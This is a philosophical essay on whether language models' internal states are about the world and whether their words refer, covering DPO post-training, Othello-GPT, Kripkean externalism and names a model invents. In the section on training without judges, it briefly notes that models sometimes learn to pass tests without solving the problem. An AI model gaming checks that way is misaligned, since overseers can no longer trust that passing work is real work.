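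The causal condition is the easier one for a language model to meet. People wrote about coconuts because they had come across them, so their writing carries information about coconuts, and training passes some of it on to the model. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered." Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to someone who has read about enriched uranium. Most of us have never been near any, but we can still think about it.

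The comparison is imperfect because a person who reads about uranium has usually handled other metals, while a model trained only on text has encountered things only through what people wrote. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on human writing is a substantial difference from animals. The dependence makes the causal chain between things and the model longer but doesn't break it.

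Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a less favourable view of the same dependence. They argue that models do not solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded. Their framework compares two routes from a person's situation *h*, which includes what the person knows and wants to find out, to claims about the world. *P*human(*h*) is the set of claims that a suitably idealized person could draw from reliable writing. *P*AI(*h*) is the set of claims that readers would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

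*P*AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*human(*h*)

and any claim that is in *P*AI(*h*) but not in *P*human(*h*) is a hallucination.

By this definition, a model that repeats the guidebooks' mistake about the village is not hallucinating, provided the guidebooks count as reliable writing, because a careful human reader would make the same mistake. In this framework, only people have a direct link to the world, through experience. This describes text prediction well, but Coelho Mollo and Millière separate how a state gets its meaning from whether it has any. A student who learns about uranium from a teacher also relies on content that someone else has grounded, yet nobody would say the student's thoughts are about nothing. If a model's states have the right function, circumventing the problem by relying on content that people have grounded may be one way to solve it.

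### What is next-word prediction for?

Writing about a village carries information about the village, but also about the writers' beliefs and spelling, so the causal link can't determine which of these a model's state represents. That depends on the state's function. The most serious objection to the argument, which Millière and Buckner trace to 2021 work by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, is that predicting the next word seems to be the wrong kind of task to give a state the function of tracking anything outside language. For example, a model that copies the guidebooks' mistake has done exactly what its training rewards.

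Butlin's objection doesn't assume that models trained to predict text can only predict text, a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A network could have many other abilities even if there were no fact about whether a given state is *mistaken* about a village.

If a state's function depends on the history that shaped it, the fact that people consult language models about real villages does little to tie the models' internal states to those villages. Someone can open paint tins with a screwdriver for years, but opening tins played no part in giving the screwdriver its shape. One could drop the historical requirement and say that a state's function depends on what people now use the model for. A state that helps a travel assistant give directions would then have the function of tracking places. But the state's content could also change overnight, with no change in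 the model, because users had found a new purpose for it.

### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière keep the historical requirement and answer Butlin's objection mainly by appealing to post-training. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one that is more accurate. A common method called direct preference optimization then takes each question, with its preferred answer *y*⁺ and its rejected answer *y*⁻, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce

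log(1 + (*r*(*y*⁻) / *r*(*y*⁺))^β)

where *r*(*y*) is how many times likelier the model has become to write *y* since this stage of training began, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. The result gets smaller as the preferred answer becomes likelier relative to the rejected one.

If the judges of a model's answers prefer true ones, training should favour internal states that carry information about the world, because that information helps the model write true answers. Those states would then have the function of tracking facts. The model could still get many facts wrong, and its errors would count as failures of that function.

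Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a "relatively marginal procedure" to make the difference between having states about the world and having none, when pretraining accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system doesn't need to be impressive for its states to be about something, since quite simple animals have states with content. They seem right about this, but they also limit their claim to subjects on which the judges emphasized accuracy. It would be strange if a model could have a state that is about aspirin because judges checked its medical answers, but a very similar state that is not about a village because no judge checked its answers on that subject.

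The formula contains nothing about the world or internal states. The world affects training only through the judges' choices, and each choice is about a whole answer.

Judges sometimes prefer an answer because it sounds true. For example, many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the judges share this belief and don't look it up, a state that tracks popular belief will get better ratings than one that tracks the truth, and the two will do equally well on other questions. According to the theory, the state's job would then be to track popular belief.

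Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it misguided to worry too much about exactly what a representation's content is, because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This is reasonable when two candidate contents always go together, but truth and popular belief often differ, and researchers could look for that difference inside a model. They could post-train two copies of a model, one with judges who check every claim and one with judges who go by their impressions, then compare how the copies internally represent common misconceptions.

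The other difficulty is that the ratings apply to whole answers, while we want to explain one internal state. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, but hearts still have a function because pumping blood helps explain why those animals survived. We would need an equally good explanation for a particular state in a network. A state that encodes the village's location may have formed in pretraining and survived post-training without improving any rating, because β keeps the model close to how it was. Post-training may also have raised the ratings in other ways, such as by making the model more likely to say that it doesn't know.

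*On measuring grounding* (2025) treats grounding as a matter of degree and credits text-only models with partial grounding from regularities in language. It also requires the mechanisms behind a system's meanings to be inside the system, not merely stipulated by outside analysts. Training with outside judges may still meet this requirement, since the predators that shaped an animal's eyesight were also outside the animal. But someone has to find the state inside the model that the judges' ratings favoured.

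### Training without judges

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement on tasks that a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematical problem or writes code, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. A confident tone doesn't affect whether code runs, so this avoids much of the trouble with judges, although models sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. If the two conditions are right, such training could give a state the job of tracking what a piece of code does. It would not do the same for "coconut" or the village, because success at algebra doesn't depend on where anything is.

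A better case is a model that learns by operating a computer. Suppose training rewards it for moving a file to the right folder. Success then depends on where the file actually is, regardless of what anyone has written about it. A state that tracked files because this led to success would meet both conditions, and files are real things, though modest ones.

However, the model has to learn from what happens, a point Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate with two robotic systems. In SayCan (2022), a language model breaks an instruction down into simple actions for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body contributes nothing to grounding the model's states. In RT-2 (2023), further training teaches a model to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal, and this plausibly favours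 states that track the objects the robot handles.

They reason similarly about CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking what the pictures show. On their account, eyes and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. Their post also cites newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines perception and action.

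It also raises the question of which part has the content in an agent that combines a language model with memory, search and the ability to run code. Suppose such an agent looks up the village on a satellite map and corrects its first answer. The agent as a whole is then sensitive to where the village is, even if the model's own record still puts it on the wrong side of the river, so someone who examined only the network would miss that sensitivity.

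In a comment under the post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers, such as oven thermostats, to guide successful behaviour. On this account, the thermostat's state probably does represent the temperature. This isn't a strange conclusion, because the account's two conditions for representing something don't require intelligence.

### A disc that nobody played

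Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim, more speculatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes give internal states a function outside language. There are usually far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose a key can be in ten places and a thousand sentences could report each place. A network could memorize all 10,000 sentences, or it could use ten states to track the key, plus some rules for reading the sentences. The second method takes much less storage and works for new sentences, so training to predict text should favour states that track the situations the text describes.

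The main example is Othello-GPT, whose record of the board developed because it helped the network predict legal moves. On this view, the record's function is to match the position, and whether it is correct depends on the actual state of the game, not just on patterns in the move lists.

That is a good reason to think the record can be mistaken, but a weaker reason to think the record is about anything beyond the text. In Othello, the rules and the list of moves together determine what is on every square, so the list can't be wrong about the position the way a guidebook can be wrong about a village. Most of the network's training games came from a program that picked legal moves at random, without anyone putting discs on a board. If the record refers to anything, it refers to positions in an abstract game, much as "seven" refers to a number.

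People played the championship games with physical discs. But if a player had opened with C4 and the official had written down D3, a network trained on the official's list would do best by following the list, and its record would then differ from the physical board. Nothing in its training would make this a mistake. So the game models may show that training on prediction can give a state the function of tracking something more abstract than a sequence of words, but they don't show that it can give a state the function of tracking physical objects.

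Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and exact rules, and expect pretraining to ground a model's states only in limited areas. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a task in which success depends on how the world is, and mention the test in which GPT-3 matched colour names with numerical codes. But GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated codes, so the examples in the prompt, not the colours, determined what counted as success.

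### Same weights, different history

Even if all of these arguments succeeded, they would not show that language models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say so explicitly, and they suggest that a model's internal states are like cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without understanding or knowing anything about them.

The historical condition limits what probes and interventions can show. A network with random, untrained weights could by chance match a trained chatbot exactly. Every probe and every edit would then give the same results on both networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the chatbot's states can be about the world, but that the untrained network's states are about nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. They add that even a little training would begin to give its states functions.

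Many people will find this hard to believe, since the lucky network would give equally good directions to the village. But anyone who accepts the historical condition must also accept that we cannot tell what a finished network's states are for by examining it.

The experiments are still needed, because a probe can find the state that carries information about the village, and an edit can show that the network uses it. Researchers could then follow that state by saving copies of the model during training, as Jin and Rinard did with a model trained on robot programs. If the state became more accurate once judges started checking answers against maps, and blocking it during training lowered the ratings, that would be good evidence that its function is to track where the village is.

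An internal state might also track something we have no word for. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models' states have contents quite unlike human concepts, because models learn so differently from people. A state might track some mixture of where a place is and how travellers tend to reach it, and a probe trained to find latitudes would still produce a latitude.

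## Do a model's words refer?

Suppose the village of Ashby is on the west bank of a river, but a language model with a bad internal map writes, "Ashby lies on the east bank." We would ordinarily say the model got Ashby wrong, which assumes that its word "Ashby" refers to the village. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory doesn't settle whether the word refers, because the theory is about a model's internal states and not its words. On the most influential account of names, the word could refer to the village even if no state inside the model is about the village.

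### Ignorance and error

Classical descriptivists hold that a name refers to its bearer because the people who use the name know something that fits only that bearer. Saul Kripke attacked this view in *Naming and Necessity* by describing people who use a name but know too little about its bearer, or have the facts wrong.

Someone in a market hears about Richard Feynman and remembers only that he is a famous physicist. That description fits Murray Gell-Mann equally well, and the person could not tell the two men apart. Yet if the person asks whether Feynman is still alive, the right answer depends on Feynman, not Gell-Mann.

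Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, adapts Kripke's argument from error against descriptivism. Martha has had no news of the outside world for years. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When Martha repeats this, she says something false about Obama, although she has no true information about him to pick him out. Koch adds that some philosophers still defend descriptivism with more carefully chosen descriptions.

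In Kripke's alternative, somebody first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and later speakers can refer to the thing without being able to identify it.

Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Even so, the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been applying it to.

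In another of Putnam's examples, an ordinary speaker can't tell an elm from a beech and believes the same things about both. If the speaker points at an elm and says, "This is a beech," the sentence is false, so "beech" must already refer to beeches. According to Putnam, this is because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

Views of this kind are called externalist, because they make reference depend partly on things outside the speaker's head.

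### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these arguments to language models through Luke, the friend whose text message about Peano matches the ants' trail in the sand. Luke has read only a one-sentence article about Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But when Luke texts "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," he says something false about Peano.

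Luke has almost no contact with Peano, but unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Suppose a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. Its lack of experience, true beliefs and ability to recognize Peano can't stop its word from referring, because Luke lacks these too and his word still refers.

Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the argument that models' words don't refer because models receive only the forms of words. They accept that form doesn't determine reference. But a model's training text consists of forms "with particular histories of referential use", and a history can fix what a word refers to even if the word's user has no access to it. This is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say about their octopus. The octopus might never learn what "coconut" refers to, but the word could still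 refer to coconuts when the octopus sends it.

Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that models' words refer. They remove one objection, which leaves open whether a model belongs to a speech community as Luke does. They think it appears to, since it converses more or less normally. One could require members of the community to draw suitable inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but models learn links between words better than they learn anything else.

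They close with a story about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The story is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because we naturally imagine that Izzy has a mind and wants to get out.

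### Reference without a world model

If a word's history fixes its reference, a language model doesn't need a world model to produce words that refer. In Lederman and Mahowald's example of a program that copies single words at random, each copied name refers, but a string of these words has no meaning as a whole, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564".

A slightly better program replaces the name in a sentence somebody wrote, producing, for example, "Plato was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald count this as a meaningful but false sentence about Plato, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models do something comparable on a larger scale. Whether a model writes intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on. This dependence makes the model's words into sentences, and each word inherits its meaning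 from the training text.

The name-swapping program keeps no record of Plato, Shakespeare or anything else. A world model may well help a large model stay intelligible over several pages, but on this account only the result matters, not how the model achieves it, just as it doesn't matter how a photocopier detects ink.

World-state evidence isn't sufficient for reference either. Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a network on everything people wrote there before the discovery of chemistry, and the two collections match letter for letter. As with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community, the two networks end up identical, and no probe or edit could tell them apart. But "water" refers to H₂O in the Earth network's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth network's.

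A model's internal record can even describe something other than what its word refers to. A model that had learned only from Luke's article might store, under "Peano", a fact that is true of Gödel rather than Peano, but its word "Peano" would still refer to Peano.

Some externalists give stored information a larger role. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and Europeans came to use it for the island by mistake. Nobody meant to change what it referred to, so on the simplest version of Kripke's account it should still refer to that part of the mainland. Gareth Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. For "Madagascar", that source is now the island.

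Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to this information is its stored statistics about the words that surround a name. Suppose that most of what a model stores under "Ashby" came from web pages about a different village called Ashby. On a theory like Evans's, the model's word might refer to that other village, even if the stored information were inaccurate. A probe could help to show what the model has stored, but finding its source would mean tracing it back through the training text.

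### Why not oxygen?

Mandelkern and Linzen explain Twin Earth by saying that H₂O, not XYZ, is part of the history of our word "water". Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that this explains less than it appears to.

Explanations usually answer a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" Paresis is a late complication of syphilis that develops in about one untreated case in ten. If we ask why John has it rather than José or Maryan, we can answer that only John had untreated syphilis. This is a good answer even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, because it identifies a relevant difference between John and the others.

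The history of "water" does the same for the question of why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But we can also ask why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H₂O that people have called "water" also contained oxygen, so oxygen has just as large a place in the word's history. Going back to the first use of the word doesn't help, since both were present when someone named the liquid.

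Ostertag then considers deference to chemists, who might reserve "water" for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also use the word for impure samples, as when they ask for a glass of water at lunch, so the rest of us would have to defer only to their scientific usage. Even their scientific usage varies, because a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a liquid that would ruin an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Deferring to the right uses seems to require the beliefs and abilities that this simple externalism was meant to do without.

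This is a good objection to the claim that history *alone* grounds reference. But it applies to people as much as to models, and it mostly concerns how a word first gets its referent. Something must have made "water" refer to H₂O rather than oxygen when people used it, and their intentions probably played a large part. A model that copies the word doesn't have to fix its referent again if it can inherit the one people gave it.

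Ostertag also questions whether models' words can refer. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if passing on a name doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Napoleon the aardvark

Kripke included the intention because a causal chain alone is not enough for reference. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, a causal chain runs from the emperor to Kripke's use of the name, but Kripke is not referring to the emperor.

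Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention can't be very demanding. Small children use names successfully without ever having thought about reference or speech communities, so at most they have an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether a model could have even that.

Koch assumes that models have no intentions and proposes a substitute for this one. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so once someone has learned a name, Koch thinks it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. But when they first learn it, something must ensure that their use will continue the existing practice. In people this is an intention, while in a language model, according to Koch, it is the design, since developers build models to use words as the training text uses them. Koch argues that this serves Kripke's purpose, which was to rule out cases like the aardvark.

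Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial. Among other things, Green notes that models learn words by very different means from people, and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that the argument is about what developers design models to do, not how models do it. Koch adds that a person who can't see a thing can still refer to it by name.

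Green proposes that a model uses real words if its output is sensitive to grammar. An English speaker who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" as a noun followed by a verb, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would contain no words. Koch answers that even this modest kind of speech act requires an intention. Someone who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" hasn't used the word "go", even if their grammar is good.

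Koch seems right that design can preserve reference in ordinary cases. But a chatbot can also adopt a user's new use of a familiar name. If a user writes, "I've called my aardvark Napoleon. What should he eat?", a chatbot will recommend ants and termites for Napoleon, and nobody would take its answer to be about the emperor. A general tendency to follow the training text can't explain why "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark here. Koch allows that a chatbot can borrow a name from a user's message, but then something has to determine whether this use of the name belongs to the chain that runs through the user's message or the one that runs through the training text. It could simply be the conversation, as a reader would understand it, or it could be a link inside the model between the name and its record of the aardvark, which researchers could look for.

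Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement altogether. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp uses involuntary reference and children's use of language to argue that mechanically repeating a name can be enough to pass on its reference. If a man mutters "Lisbon" in his sleep, it seems natural to say that the word refers to the city, although he intends nothing by it.

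On Pepp's view, a parrot's words might refer too, which is less strange than it sounds if we separate word reference from speaker reference. A parrot that repeats "Lisbon" isn't talking about Lisbon, but the word it repeats may still be the city's name, just as it is on a photocopy.

### People refer, words don't

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the whole approach and defend internalism. On this view, the meanings of words are instructions to systems in the mind, and people refer, not words.

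Baggio and Murphy reply in part that externalists choose convenient examples. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but the history of "democracy" or "love" seems to lead back to concepts. "Here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and it is unclear where a language model is. Koch would extend the externalist account to many more words, including "money" and "point guard", arguing that people can introduce a word for whatever kind of thing certain examples belong to. Even so, Baggio and Murphy are right that showing that a model's "Peano" refers doesn't show that all its words do. "Here" may not need a mind behind it, since it can be used on a printed map marked "You are here", but the map needs a location, and a chatbot has no obvious one.

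They also object that the pieces of text that models process may not have histories. One OpenAI system splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has ever used "lessness" as a word. This objection is weaker, because printers used to assemble words from single letters, and the names in their books still referred to people. Lederman and Mahowald similarly reply that a program trained on letters could produce meaningful words if it reliably produced words.

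Baggio and Murphy then imagine a model trained entirely on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think such a model would obviously not matter to the theory of reference, even if it wrote as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can agree, because accidental trails have no history of use. The example also illustrates the externalist's point, since the two models could have very similar internal states. If only one of them produces names that refer, the difference must come from its history.

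Baggio and Murphy deny that a model's words refer, but they still want to call a chatbot's claims true or false. If a model's biography of Peano says that he taught in Bologna, they want to say that it is mistaken, not just that a reader could interpret it as mistaken. They suggest that the text is *about* Peano although neither the model nor its words refer to him. But something has to connect the sentence to Peano for it to be false of him and not of somebody else. They appeal to the fact that human language already has a term for the thing in question, which is close to saying that the model's word gets its connection to that thing from us.

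World-state evidence matters more on their view than on the externalist one, because they list world models, together with intentions, among the things that allow people to refer. They deny that language models have the necessary mental structures. A network with an accurate and usable record of a situation has something resembling a world model, so the experiments are at least relevant to that denial, though they would not show that the network has intentions.

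### A name nobody has used before

Inheritance can explain why a model's word refers to something only if people in the training text already used the word to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, grew paranoid, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though presumably nobody in the training text had called him that.

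Lederman and Mahowald think another task is even harder to explain by inheritance. A model draws a new picture with typed characters, names some of its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a castle and calls the left tower "Bramble" and the right tower "Thistle". No earlier use of "Bramble" can have referred to the left tower, because that tower didn't exist until the model drew it. In an earlier version of the paper, they said that much more work was needed to establish how reliably models can do this. In the published version, they assume that models succeed, and current chatbots generally do with simple drawings.

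Perhaps the name gets its reference from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

The people who rated the model's answers in post-training might supply it, but a model without post-training could probably produce much the same text. The developers might supply it, as a thermometer's makers do when the thermometer displays a temperature nobody has thought about. But if one team built a model only to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built an identical model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot could produce new names that refer.

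The user who asked for the picture might intend the new names to refer to its parts. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a random process could generate the same request by chance. They think the names would still refer, even with no user to intend anything.

They find the last possibility, the reader, the most promising. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that a text means whatever would give its interpreter the most knowledge. But if a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before wet weather, an English speaker could learn a lot from the frog even though it wouldn't be using the English word.

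These replies aren't equally strong. Someone who thinks that "Bramble" refers because of the user's intentions can deny that it would refer if the request had come about by accident. That isn't obviously wrong, since we have few settled opinions about requests that nobody made. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the view that a model's inherited words refer and its invented names don't. But anyone who holds that view has to say that "Bramble has a flag" isn't true of anything, even when the reader can see the tower and the flag.

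### What the model had in mind

On Kripke's account, someone who introduces a new name must intend to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists can attribute such an intention to a model if doing so best explains its behaviour. Interpretationists judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how many situations it covers and how easy it is to use.

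For example, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, the model's weights explain all of this, but nobody could work through them. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes what it was told about Lu, and this also predicts what the model will say next. In the same way, the simplest explanation of the castle conversation is that the model intends "Bramble" to name the left tower.

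Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better knowledge of a model's mechanisms to undermine the case for such an intention, but mechanisms could matter more than they suggest. They accept that someone who talked for an hour to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could wrongly conclude that it had beliefs, when an explanation in terms of stored responses would better predict its mistakes. Similarly, if we found that a model handled new names by a shortcut that failed whenever the picture changed, its intentions would explain less than they had seemed to.

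Pepp offers an alternative that requires less than a full intention. Millière and Buckner describe it as a capacity for "basic reference", a way of having a particular object in mind that comes before language. Models might have this capacity by processing their inputs and their own output. Pepp's 2016 draft *What Determines the Reference of Names?* had already distinguished thinking of a thing from being able to tell which thing one is thinking of. So a model could have the tower in mind even if it couldn't pick it out from a row of similar towers.

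Internal evidence matters more for basic reference, since having something in mind is presumably a matter of what goes on inside the system. One plausible source of such evidence is the internal numbering that models used in the stories about drinks. Millière and Buckner describe a related finding, in which models link a thing to its attributes by attaching a "binding ID" to each.

Researchers could test whether a model links "Bramble" to its record of the left tower by exchanging the two towers' internal markers and checking whether the model now says that Thistle has the flag. They could also flip the picture so that the tower the model named "Bramble" is on the right. If "Bramble" is only short for "the tower on the left", the model should now use it for the other tower. If the model instead says that Bramble has moved to the right, it is using the name for the tower itself, as people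 normally use names.

A positive result would not be enough for reference, since models use the same kind of marker for invented people and things. But the castle exists, as a pattern of characters in the conversation. The model also has unusually direct contact with it, because those characters are part of its input, whereas all of a text-trained model's information about coconuts comes from people's writing. If the tower's characters produce the record and the record controls how the model uses "Bramble", there is a good case for basic reference to the tower, though one could still ask whether training has given the record the function of tracking it.

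We need different evidence in the Robespierre case, because the facts GPT-4 gave don't settle whom it chose. The abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades, wrote the best-known pamphlet in support of the third estate. Louis de Saint-Just sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and went to the guillotine with him. And if Kripke is right, we shouldn't decide whom a name refers to by counting how many of the facts fit each candidate.

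Researchers could instead check whether the model has a record of the chosen person before it writes its first clue. If changing that record from Robespierre to Saint-Just changed both the clues and the model's final answer, there would be good reason to say that "Marion Starlight" referred to the recorded person all along. If they found no such record, the model might have made up plausible clues and settled on a person only later. An interpretationist could check this without looking inside the model, by stopping it after the first clue and asking for the answer many times. If the answer kept changing, it would be hard to maintain that the model had intended the name for anyone in particular.

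In the castle example, the uncertainty may not last long. If the user replies, "Put a bigger flag on Bramble," the user's "Bramble" refers to the tower, because the user can see it and intends to talk about it. From then on, the model can borrow the name from the user in the ordinary way.
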